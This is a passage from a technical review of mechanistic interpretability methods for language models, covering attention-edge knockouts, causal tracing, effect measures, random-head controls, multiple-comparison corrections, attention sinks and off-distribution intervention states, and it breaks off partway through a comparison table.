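Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. A second effective site was the last position in the final layers, where attention mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right.

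Causal tracing tests whether one vector is enough to recover the answer when the rest of the subject is corrupted, while knockout tests whether an edge is necessary when everything else is intact. Geva and colleagues describe this as the difference between where information is located and where it propagates. The results fit together. Much of the subject's information is already at "Music" by layer 15, and attention moves it to "by" some layers later, a delay that neither method alone would have shown.

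In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a case where restoration and removal tests seemed to give conflicting results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token did much to recover the answer. They then restored the subject's vector but kept the single attention layer with the most concentrated effect corrupted. The recovery shrank by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they did the same to a feed-forward layer.

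When Choe and colleagues instead set the attention outputs at that token to zero over five consecutive layers, the model's top 50 tokens contained far fewer words related to the subject. They attribute the weak one-layer result to other attention routes around that layer, and conclude that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen's recall than in GPT-2's. That is plausible, but the second test not only covers five layers instead of one but also replaces the outputs with zeros, which may itself do harm. Their knockout also removes a whole attention update at one position rather than a chosen edge.

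### Label words, two-step questions and retrieved text

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used reasoning similar to that of Geva and colleagues to study in-context learning, where a prompt contains worked examples of a task. For example, a prompt might give one film review followed by "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and then a new review for the model to label. They hypothesized that information from the examples moves to these label words in early layers, and from there to the last position in later layers.

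To test the first half, they stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text in either the first or the last five layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and checked how often the model still chose the same label. Blocking the first five layers changed the model's output markedly. Blocking the last five had almost no effect, and neither did isolating randomly chosen words. The random words make this a stronger design than one curve alone, because they rule out that isolating just any word in the early layers would change the output as much.

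The researchers did not test the second half of the hypothesis this way. They showed that the label word that gets more attention from the last position tends to be the label the model predicts, with a score of nearly 0.8 in the later layers (chance is 0.5). This correlation with attention weights does not establish whether the model uses what those edges carry.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) extended the idea of ordered stages to two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. It found that models identify Lennon in early layers and look for the spouse only afterwards, in later layers that may no longer hold the necessary knowledge. If so, starting the second step earlier should help. To test this, the researchers copied vectors from later layers into earlier ones. In up to 66 per cent of the questions a model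 had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

Unlike a knockout, this tests the order of the stages by changing it. But a question counts as corrected if any copy works, so the figure measures how often at least one copy works, not how often one copy chosen in advance would help.

The route also depends on the prompt. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, placed a short passage containing the answer before each question and blocked edges in Llama 2 and Phi-2. Blocking the last position from reading the subject in the question now lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 per cent. Blocking it from reading the answer's tokens in the passage lowered the probability by 20 per cent in Llama 2 and 25 per cent in Phi-2. Blocking a subject therefore does not always cause a large drop, which counts against the view that the drops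 in Geva and colleagues' experiment were only a side effect of the method. The models may still have used the subject, because a passage about the Space Needle, for example, is likely to name it, and the last position could read the name there.

### What held up in newer models

The late drop for the subject has been the most stable of the 2023 findings. In 2025 Endy and colleagues saw it in Mamba, three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral. The early peak for the relation has been less stable. It was clear in GPT-2 at several sizes, but the Mamba models depended on the relation mainly in later layers.

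In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) had already found exceptions among transformers. They blocked edges in three multilingual models, with windows of about 18 per cent of the layers. The subject again mattered most in later layers, but the other tokens mattered throughout. In XGLM, blocking the other tokens caused the largest drop early, but the effect lasted to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the drop peaked once early and once late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that they cannot determine the path the relation takes from knockout alone.

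The researchers therefore turned to counterfactual patching. One layer at a time, they replaced the vector at the last position of "The language spoken in Germany is" with the vector at the last position of "The capital of France is". In certain middle layers, the patched model tended to answer "Berlin". The patched-in vector evidently held the request for a capital but no country yet, so the model applied the request to Germany. In later layers the model answered "Paris", so the vector already held the answer by then. This is direct evidence that the relation reaches the last position before the answer does, and it doesn't depend on how much blocking attention edges lowers performance.

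In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blocked attention edges in Llama 3.2 3B using a six-layer window. They marked the relation by hand, so in "The official religion in Thailand is" it was only "religion" rather than every word outside the subject. Blocking the subject and blocking the relation both caused their main drops in layers 10 to 20. The curves overlap too much to show which came first, which is a limit of blocking in windows. The narrower definition of the relation may partly explain the difference from GPT-2, since it leaves out the function words and usually the first position.

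As in the French and German example, evidence from the vectors was more informative. At layer 16, the top-scoring token at the last position was the relation word or a synonym in 43 per cent of English prompts. The correct answer began to replace it at about layer 15 and did so most often around layer 21. Lu and colleagues' results thus support the original order for many prompts, though in more than half of them the top-scoring token at layer 16 was not the relation word or a synonym.

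Attention's role in the final stage also varies. In XGLM and EuroLLM, feed-forward networks did much of the extraction in most languages, but attention dominated in English. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers and found that attention carries the subject to the last position, where feed-forward networks promote the answers. A drop after blocking attention to the subject doesn't show whether the blocked edge carries a finished answer or only the subject's name, which later layers use to compute the answer.

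The account of the enrichment stage has changed most. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vectors at one layer, fed them to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. If GPT-2 works similarly, much of the later rise in subject-related words that Geva and colleagues measured is not needed to answer the given prompt.

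Hochman and colleagues also searched for a smallest set of layers that had to process the subject for the model to answer correctly. The set usually contained several layers, and it skipped at least one layer in between in 33 per cent of the prompts for Llama and 79 per cent for Qwen. In about 15 per cent of these sets, later positions needed correct information about the subject from the first layer, before the model could have enriched it much. For those facts, a late peak in the knockout curve would not reflect part of the transfer. In roughly 80 per cent of the prompts, a different, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer, though Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether the models use these alternatives in a normal run.

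## How large must a drop be, and compared with what?

The largest drop in the factual-recall experiments was 60 per cent of the answer's probability. Whether that is a lot depends on the starting probability, the measure, and how much blocking other edges lowers the probability. If blocking any edges in the same layers lowers it by 60 per cent, the drop is no evidence that these edges are special.

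### One drop in five measures

Suppose blocking a set of attention edges lowers the probability $p$ of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.38 on one prompt and from 0.10 to 0.04 on another. The five usual measures of these drops are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | 0.95 to 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right token ranks first | Right, then possibly wrong | Probably wrong both times |
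| Probability | $p$ | −0.57 | −0.06 |
| Relative probability | Change in $p$ divided by its starting value | −60% | −60% |
| Log-probability | $\ln p$ | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Logit difference | Logit of the right token minus logit of a wrong one | −3.43 | −0.98 |

The last row assumes that the model chooses between only two tokens, so that the logit difference equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The relative change in probability and the change in log-probability are the same for both drops because they depend only on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which is 0.4 both times. The log-odds also depend on the probability of the wrong answer, which rises more than twelvefold on the first prompt, from 0.05 to 0.62, and hardly at all on the second, from 0.90 to 0.96. As percentage changes in log-probability, the same drops would be roughly 1,790 and 40 per cent.

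The logit difference is the measure closest to how the model computes its answer, because each logit is a linear function of the residual stream, apart from a final normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses it for this reason. If a block lowers the right answer's logit by 2 and changes nothing else, a probability of 0.95 on one prompt falls to 0.72, a probability of 0.50 on a second falls to 0.12, and a probability of 0.10 on a third falls to 0.015. The fall in probability is largest for the second prompt (38 points) and the relative fall is largest for the third (85 per cent), although the logit difference falls by 2 on all three.

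But a logit difference compares only two tokens, so it misses anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the task with Mary and John on OLMoE, a model with about a billion active parameters. OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 per cent of prompts, but the right name is its top token on only 58.6 per cent, because other words often outrank both names. When Xu replaced the outputs of five heads that attend to the repeated name with their average, top-token accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Doing the same to five name movers lowered top-token accuracy by 18 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the first group would seem unimportant, although replacing its outputs removed about three quarters of the margin between the names.

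Other papers found equally wide disagreement between measures. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), the same ablation scored 1.95 standard deviations on the model's loss and 52.5 on the correct token's logit. The paper recommends the logit as the main indicator, with accuracy and loss alongside it. But if a block lowers every logit equally, the correct token's logit falls while all the probabilities stay the same. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to rank prompt tokens by how much they mattered for an output token. The rankings based on the output token's logit, log-probability and probability correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

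### Floors, ceilings and selected prompts

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and a loss of confidence does not change it unless another token becomes the most probable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows both limits in GPT-2 small. In one task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. It is right 99.5 per cent of the time, but its mean log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. The right word can therefore lose considerable probability and still rank first. On simple sums the model scores 0 per cent, so blocking attention edges cannot lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer can still fall from its mean of −7.44.

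Researchers avoid the floor by testing only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Geva and colleagues did, but this biases the measured drop upward. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 prompts right, and a block randomly turns 6 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 60 per cent overall, but on the 60 selected prompts it falls from 100 to 90 per cent, because those answers can only get worse. Continuous measures have a milder form of this bias, because a prompt that barely passed the selection is more likely to fall back than to improve.

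Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, kept only the 45 to 50 per cent of sentence pairs on which each model already showed the preference they wanted to explain. They acknowledge that their results do not cover the models' failures. Running a control block on the same prompts removes much of the bias from this selection, because the bias affects the control too.

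### When a block improves the answer

If blocking an edge improves the answer, the usual interpretation is that the edge carried a competing or distracting signal. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They added five irrelevant images to each question. The model answered 2,323 questions correctly without the extra images but not reliably with them, and 4,118 correctly either way. Blocking all text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 repaired the answers to 47 per cent of the first group and damaged the answers to 5 per cent of the second.

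That is roughly 1,100 answers gained and 200 lost. If Huynh and colleagues had tested only questions that the model got right with the extra images present, they would have seen a small drop and missed the improvement. The first group has the opposite bias, because answers selected for being wrong can only improve. But blocking only the position that produces the answer from attending to the irrelevant images repaired just 3 per cent of them. Stopping image tokens from attending to anything before their own image repaired 10 per cent and damaged 57 per cent of the second group.

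Accuracy can also rise because of renormalisation, since text tokens that cannot attend to the irrelevant images attend more to the relevant one. Huynh and colleagues replaced the five extra images with black ones of the same size to separate the effect of the images' content from the effect of their number. Averaged over three models, black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and real images lowered it by 13.3. Most of the harm therefore depends on what the images show, although black images may also attract less attention.

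The effect of blocking can change sign with depth. On one selected prompt in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, blocking attention to the worked examples raised the log-probability of the right answer in early layers and lowered it after about layer 13. Blocking across all layers would combine the two effects and could produce almost no net change.

### Why an 81-point drop can be weaker evidence than a 69-point drop

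In another of Xu's experiments, OLMo 1B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week. Ablating five selected heads lowered its accuracy by 81 points. Ablating five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The selected heads are at the very start of the model, where ablating almost any heads does damage. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads selected for comparing years lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it at all. The smaller drop in Pythia is much better evidence that the selected heads have a specific function.

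Removing random heads can even hurt performance more than removing selected ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Removing up to 50 of the heads that ranked highest for gene regulation did not significantly hurt performance, while removing random heads did.

### Huang's checks on head ablation

Huang started from an error in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2. Each layer of the model joins the outputs of 12 heads and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after this mixing, so it removed a little of every head instead of the whole of one. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct ablation. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

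With the corrected code, Huang chose the five heads that mattered most on 100 copying prompts and tested them on 100 new ones. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.03 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.05 for 1,000 sets from the same layers, and no set in either group reached 0.41.

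But blocking the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to sums, by about 0.27. The effect on copying was only 0.14 larger, and about 8 per cent of random sets of heads showed a difference as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.06, which about 27 per cent of random sets matched. So the five heads matter for copying, but the experiment does not show that they are specialised for it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did pass this test. Sums are also a questionable comparison for a model that cannot do them, because a drop of 0.27 in the log-probability of a very unlikely answer may not be comparable to the same drop for a likely one.

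Blocking an edge changes a score inside one head, before any mixing, so this error does not arise. A similar error arises if the code sets the weight to zero after the softmax instead of blocking the score before it, which turns the experiment into value zeroing. The model still runs and the answer may still get worse, so only a direct check of the weights would reveal the mistake.

The advice about floors, ceilings and new data also applies to edges, but random controls are harder to build. Huang made the 1,000 control sets by averaging effects already measured for single heads. Researchers usually block many edges together, and the effects of blocking each edge don't add up, so each control set needs its own run. Random edges are also a weak comparison, because most edges in a long prompt carry very little attention weight.

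### A controlled edge experiment

*Deneb-Vritra* is a good example of how to control an edge knockout. It studies Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that assigns a text to one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. To test whether the name or the description determines the choice, the researchers moved every name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name and the wrong description on 67 per cent of 320 questions. They call this the name shortcut.

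The researchers first checked their code. With no edges blocked, its outputs differed from the original model's by at most 0.00006, and the attention weights in every head summed to one. They then blocked one kind of edge at a time in windows of four layers. They counted ten kinds of block, and the table gives the results for six of them in layers 14 to 17 of 28. They used two sets of options to select heads and layers, and held out the other two for testing.

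| Edges blocked | Name shortcut, selection sets (%) | Name shortcut, held-out sets (%) | Accuracy with original names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Marker to its own name | 13.1 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Marker to its own description | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Marker to the question | 58.1 | 75.0 | 90.9 |
| Marker to the text | 58.8 | 76.2 | 90.3 |
| Marker to other options | 61.9 | 71.9 | 90.3 |
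| Name to its own description | 66.9 | 76.9 | 89.7 |

Over all 320 questions, blocking the markers from attending to their names reduced the shortcut rate from 67 to 16 per cent. Blocking them from attending to their descriptions increased it, as expected if name and description compete. The other kinds of block changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window, about the width of the confidence interval on the starting rate.

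These controls also make renormalisation an unlikely explanation. In the middle layers, an average of 27 per cent of the markers' attention goes to the question. Only 12 per cent goes to their own names, even in the six layers where names receive most. Blocking the question therefore shifts more weight on average than blocking the names, yet it leaves the shortcut unchanged. Individual heads can differ from this average, and in one head in layer 16 the names receive 75 per cent.

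Accuracy held steady at 90 per cent, which shows that the block does little general damage. Laya may still use names on ordinary questions, because there the name and the description point to the same option, and losing one need not lower accuracy. When the researchers deleted the descriptions, the same block lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 61.5 per cent on the full set of 951 questions.

They had also written down numerical predictions before the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7, and expected blocking there to reduce the shortcut by at least 15 points. Blocking those layers changed it by at most 0.6 points. Without a written prediction, they could easily have presented layers 14 to 17 as the place where names should be expected to matter.

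The window was nearly the same in five versions of Laya, but all five share one architecture, and language models wrote and labelled the questions.

### Finding a fair comparison

Each control tests a different alternative explanation of a drop.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Other edges in the same layers | Any block in these layers does as much harm |
| The same number of edges, with the same total attention weight | The harm comes from how much attention the block moves |
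| The same edges in random heads of the same layers | The chosen heads are not special |
| An unrelated task | The block damages the model in general |
| New data | The edges looked important by chance in the data used to choose them |
| A stricter threshold when there are many tests | One of many blocks was bound to stand out |

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, built much of this matching into the task. They showed the model Qwen3-VL-8B a grid of four pictures and asked a question that could be answered from one of them. They then blocked 100 selected heads from attending either to that picture or to one of the others. Both blocks affect the same heads and equally large areas, so subtracting one drop from the other removes any damage they have in common. With the best selection of heads, hiding the right picture lowered the answer's probability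 by 0.38 more than hiding a wrong one did, out of a possible 0.72. With heads selected by what the last token attends to, the difference was at most 0.007.

An earlier control in the same study was less useful. Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads from attending to an image that showed none of the four possible answers, and the probability of the nominally right answer hardly changed. The model could only guess in this case, so little change was to be expected even if the block did general damage. They therefore also blocked sets of heads meant to cause general damage, including whole layers and up to 400 random heads. These sets scored at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the selected heads. The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so heavy attention to the image does not explain the drop either.

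*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared four attention edges, which accounted for two-thirds of the effect under study, with random sets of four edges that had the same types and destinations. The median random set removed 9 per cent of the effect, and the chosen set was at the 99th percentile.

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* tested the effect of blocking edges in two or three heads per model. Blocking the related identity from attending to the cultural item weakened the link by 9 to 23 per cent in all eight models. As a control, blocking the unrelated identity instead strengthened the link by 5 to 6 per cent in the four instruction-tuned models. Blocking the related identity in 400 random sets of heads from the same layers never had as large an effect as blocking it in the chosen heads.

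The two blocks probably don't remove equal attention weight, though. The researchers selected these heads because their attention from identity to item differs between related and unrelated pairs. They concede that choosing and testing the heads on the same distinction makes the test partly circular. Similar percentages can also correspond to very different absolute changes. In Mistral Nemo, the block weakened the link by 17 per cent in the base version and 12 per cent in the instruction-tuned one, but in log-odds these changes are about 0.02 and 0.11.

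Punzo and colleagues made a demanding comparison between sets of edges of equal size, though their edges link components such as heads and feed-forward networks, not positions in the text. The models they studied tend to continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing or an event. Ablating the 20 edges ranked highest by estimated importance left at most 6 per cent of the contrast between the two kinds of sentence. When they instead ablated sets of 20 drawn from the 180 edges ranked next, at least 58 per cent remained in every set they tried.

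This test is harder to pass than one against average random edges, because the alternatives were also highly ranked and the comparison was with the ones that lowered performance most. But passing it doesn't show that the top 20 edges are specific to animacy. One of the highest-scoring edges leads from the input to the first feed-forward network, and many other tasks probably need it too. Blocking the same edges on an unrelated task would test this.

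### How many blocks and how many controls

A knockout study that blocks three kinds of edge in 24 windows produces 72 results. If none of the edges mattered and each result had a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant, three or four would look significant on average. The largest drop across the windows is therefore weaker evidence than a drop of the same size in a window the researcher chose beforehand.

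Correcting for this requires many control runs. Kadir and Sonntag compared 12 ways of selecting heads, at first with 20 random sets each. A selection that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if it were the only comparison. With 12 comparisons, their Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, about 0.0042, which is impossible to reach with 20 random sets. They ran 250 sets for two of the selections, and both beat every set. The resulting p-values of 1/251, just under 0.0040, were barely small enough. Several other selections had also beaten all 20 random sets but were not significant after the correction.

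## Can a large drop appear although the edge carried nothing relevant?

It can, because blocking an edge also raises the head's attention weights on the remaining positions. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value is 0 and 0.1 to a token whose value is 5. Its output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If a researcher blocks the edge to the first token, the second token's weight rises to 1 and the output becomes 5. The blocked edge had added nothing to the output, yet blocking it made the output ten times as large. If the later layers work properly only when this output is small, the model's answer may get much worse.

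### Why models form attention sinks

This situation is common in language models because many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads. BERT and vision models also have sinks.

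The usual explanation is that a head's softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts nearly all of it on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

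Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar for the model to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at all positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found that models trained on very short texts formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed more. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the start token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model.

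Blocking the start token therefore activates heads that were nearly idle. If a head put a weight of 0.8 on that token, the block makes its other weights five times as large.

A drop after blocking attention to a fixed start token cannot be a loss of information about the prompt. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same token, this position has the same vector in every prompt, at every layer. Only the weight a head puts on it varies, depending on the query and the other keys. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in models of images and text are not inert and encode global information. This may be true of a sink on an image patch, which can take in information from other patches, but a fixed start token under a causal mask cannot encode information about a particular prompt.

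### When the sink is part of the subject

In "Beats Music is owned by", the first position holds "Beats", which is half of the subject. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that GPT-2 small forms an attention sink at the first position whatever token is there. In 300 texts of 40 tokens, positions in the second half gave the first position 56 per cent of their attention on average. When the researchers set the first token's embedding to zero, the average stayed at 56 per cent. When they gave the first position the vector that normally marks the second position, the average fell to 2 per cent.

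The first feed-forward network turns the vector that marks position 1 into very large numbers on a few coordinates. A constant term in the queries then gives a high score to any key with these numbers, so almost every later position attends to position 1. The larger GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has the same design, so "Beats" is probably its attention sink.

Suppose a head at "by" has a weight of 0.6 on "Beats", 0.3 on "Music" and 0.1 on the other three words together. Blocking only "Music" makes the remaining weights 1.43 times as large, and most of the weight is still on "Beats", the attention sink. Blocking both words makes the remaining weights ten times as large, and the head's output comes entirely from "is owned by". The second block therefore disrupts the head much more, for a reason unrelated to who owns Beats Music.

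The damage from losing the sink could be confined to certain layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues excluded the first three layers and the last layer from their averages because sinks are weaker there. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average but 83 per cent in one layer. Blocking that token would multiply a head's other weights by 1.9 if the token had the average share, and by 5.9 if it had the share measured in that layer.

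Geva and colleagues tested prompts where the subject comes later. Blocking the subject in these prompts leaves the first position, which acts as the attention sink, readable, and the drop still occurred in the same layers. Their test of single subject tokens in GPT-2 is stronger evidence. They blocked every subject token except the first, so the sink stayed readable in every prompt, including those that begin with the subject. The answer's probability still typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent, so losing the sink cannot be the reason.

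Evidence also suggests that the first position doesn't supply the answer itself. When the last position could read only the first one, attention never produced the answer in either model, even though the first position holds part of the subject's name in many prompts. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the transformers it analyses, normalisation turns different sink tokens into nearly the same vector, so little of the original word may remain for attention to read. This is less certain for GPT-2.

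However, these tests do not show how much of the drop comes from losing the sink. Leaving the first position readable made the drop 20 points smaller, but in prompts that begin with the subject, this also restores part of the subject's name. The 20 points therefore combine the effect of the sink with that of some real information. Geva and colleagues also did not match the blocks by attention weight. If the last subject token receives more attention than the others, blocking it moves more weight, which might explain part of its larger effect. Losing the sink did not create the subject's drop, but it probably made it larger.

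### States that no prompt produces

Blocking edges to a sink is one way to do general damage. More broadly, a block may put the model in an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state that never occurs when the model runs normally. Training has shaped how the later layers respond to normal states, so we may learn little about how the model works from their response to other states.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can produce a state outside a model's normal range. Suppose a model's normal states fill a two-dimensional disc of radius 1 around the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from the state (0, 1). The combined state (1, 1) is about 1.41 from the origin, so it lies outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal on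 its own.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods of editing a model's internal states on trained models. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, one replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features), and one swaps a learned part of the state between two prompts. With all three, the edited states differed from normal states more than normal states differed from each other.

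Such a difference need not matter. Let $\psi$ be the rest of the model after the edited layer, and let $X$ be the set of states under study. An added vector $v$ is harmless to claims about the overall behaviour of $\psi$ if

$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive in normal runs but affects the output after the edit. One of their examples is a network with four inputs and three units:

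$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The network outputs class A if the units sum to more than zero. The normal inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give sums of 0.25 and 0.5. For class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give 0. The third unit is zero for all four inputs.

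A researcher now wants to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). For this input, the first two units are zero and the third is 0.5, so the network chooses A. The edit gives the expected answer only through a unit that no normal input of either class activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state to the nearest mixture of normal class A states, the effect disappeared.

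An edit can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the same edited state gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Normal inputs do not produce class C unless that value is at least 1. A test on only a few prompts could easily miss the changed answer.

Grant and colleagues tested methods that replace or shift internal vectors, but they did not test edge blocking, so applying their result to it is an inference. Blocking is gentler in one respect, because the head's output is still an average of real value vectors. But a head that normally attends mostly to the sink may never produce that average in an ordinary run. When a researcher blocks all heads in nine layers, many outputs change together, and their combination may be as abnormal as the point (1, 1) even if each output is plausible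 by itself.

An off-distribution state may also be a bigger problem for a knockout than for the methods that Grant and colleagues tested. Those methods are usually meant to produce one particular new answer, which random damage is unlikely to do. In a knockout, researchers look only for a worse answer, and almost any malfunction will produce one.

### Can a test find the harmful cases?

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the benchmark prompts, but became active when an edit pushed the model beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million edits, for example to make the model continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she".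 They could switch the planted pathways off, so they knew which successful edits had depended on them.

The table gives the results of three detection methods on successful edits. Each number is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an edit that depended on a planted pathway than to one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover different models and tasks.

| Method | Pathway takes some units outside their normal range | Every unit stays within its normal range |
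|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edited state to the nearest normal state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Force later units back into their normal range and measure the loss | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| First move later activity towards nearby normal states, then do the same | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Edits that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to normal states than edits that worked for the right one, so distance was often worse than chance at telling them apart. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the model's decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. A researcher therefore can't establish that an edit worked for the right reason by showing that the edited state looks normal.

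Forcing later units back into their normal range worked well when the pathway had pushed some of them out of it, but was much less reliable when each unit was within its normal range and only their combination was abnormal. Liu and Chen regard the latter case as unsolved.

They also looked for hidden pathways in models without planted ones. For the standard editing methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended heavily on units outside their normal range. This suggests that these methods rarely use hidden pathways that rely on out-of-range units, but it is almost no evidence about pathways that rely only on abnormal combinations. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion had caught 80 to 94 per cent of the edits that used out-of-range units, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used only abnormal combinations.

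Hidden pathways were most common when an algorithm searched for the edit. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successful edits mainly used those pathways. An attention knockout is not trained this way, so it is less likely to act through a hidden pathway. But a researcher who tries many heads and windows and reports the largest drop is also searching, and will favour the blocks that do the most damage for any reason.

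We also can't apply Liu and Chen's method directly to knockouts, because it checks only feed-forward units at the last position and would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention.

### Edges that carry the same thing in every prompt

A large drop can also be real evidence that the model needs what an edge carries, even when the edge carries no information about the answer. The edge may carry information about the format, such as that the reply should be a single letter, or about where the text begins. Such an edge is an enabling condition, which means the model cannot answer without it, but the edge would carry the same information if the answer were different.

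A model can depend heavily on a start token, even though the token is identical in every text and so carries no information about the prompt. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the start token always came first. When they deleted it at test time, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. The share of heads with a strong attention sink fell from 91 per cent to almost zero. In a model trained without a fixed start token, leaving the token out changed the loss by only 0.01. Deleting a token is not the same as blocking attention to it, but the example shows that a model can need a token that does not carry the answer.

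We can tell these cases apart by replacing the value with one from a matched prompt that has a different answer. The table compares an edge that carries the answer, an enabling condition, and the sink described at the start of this section.

| | Carries the answer | Enabling condition | Sink |
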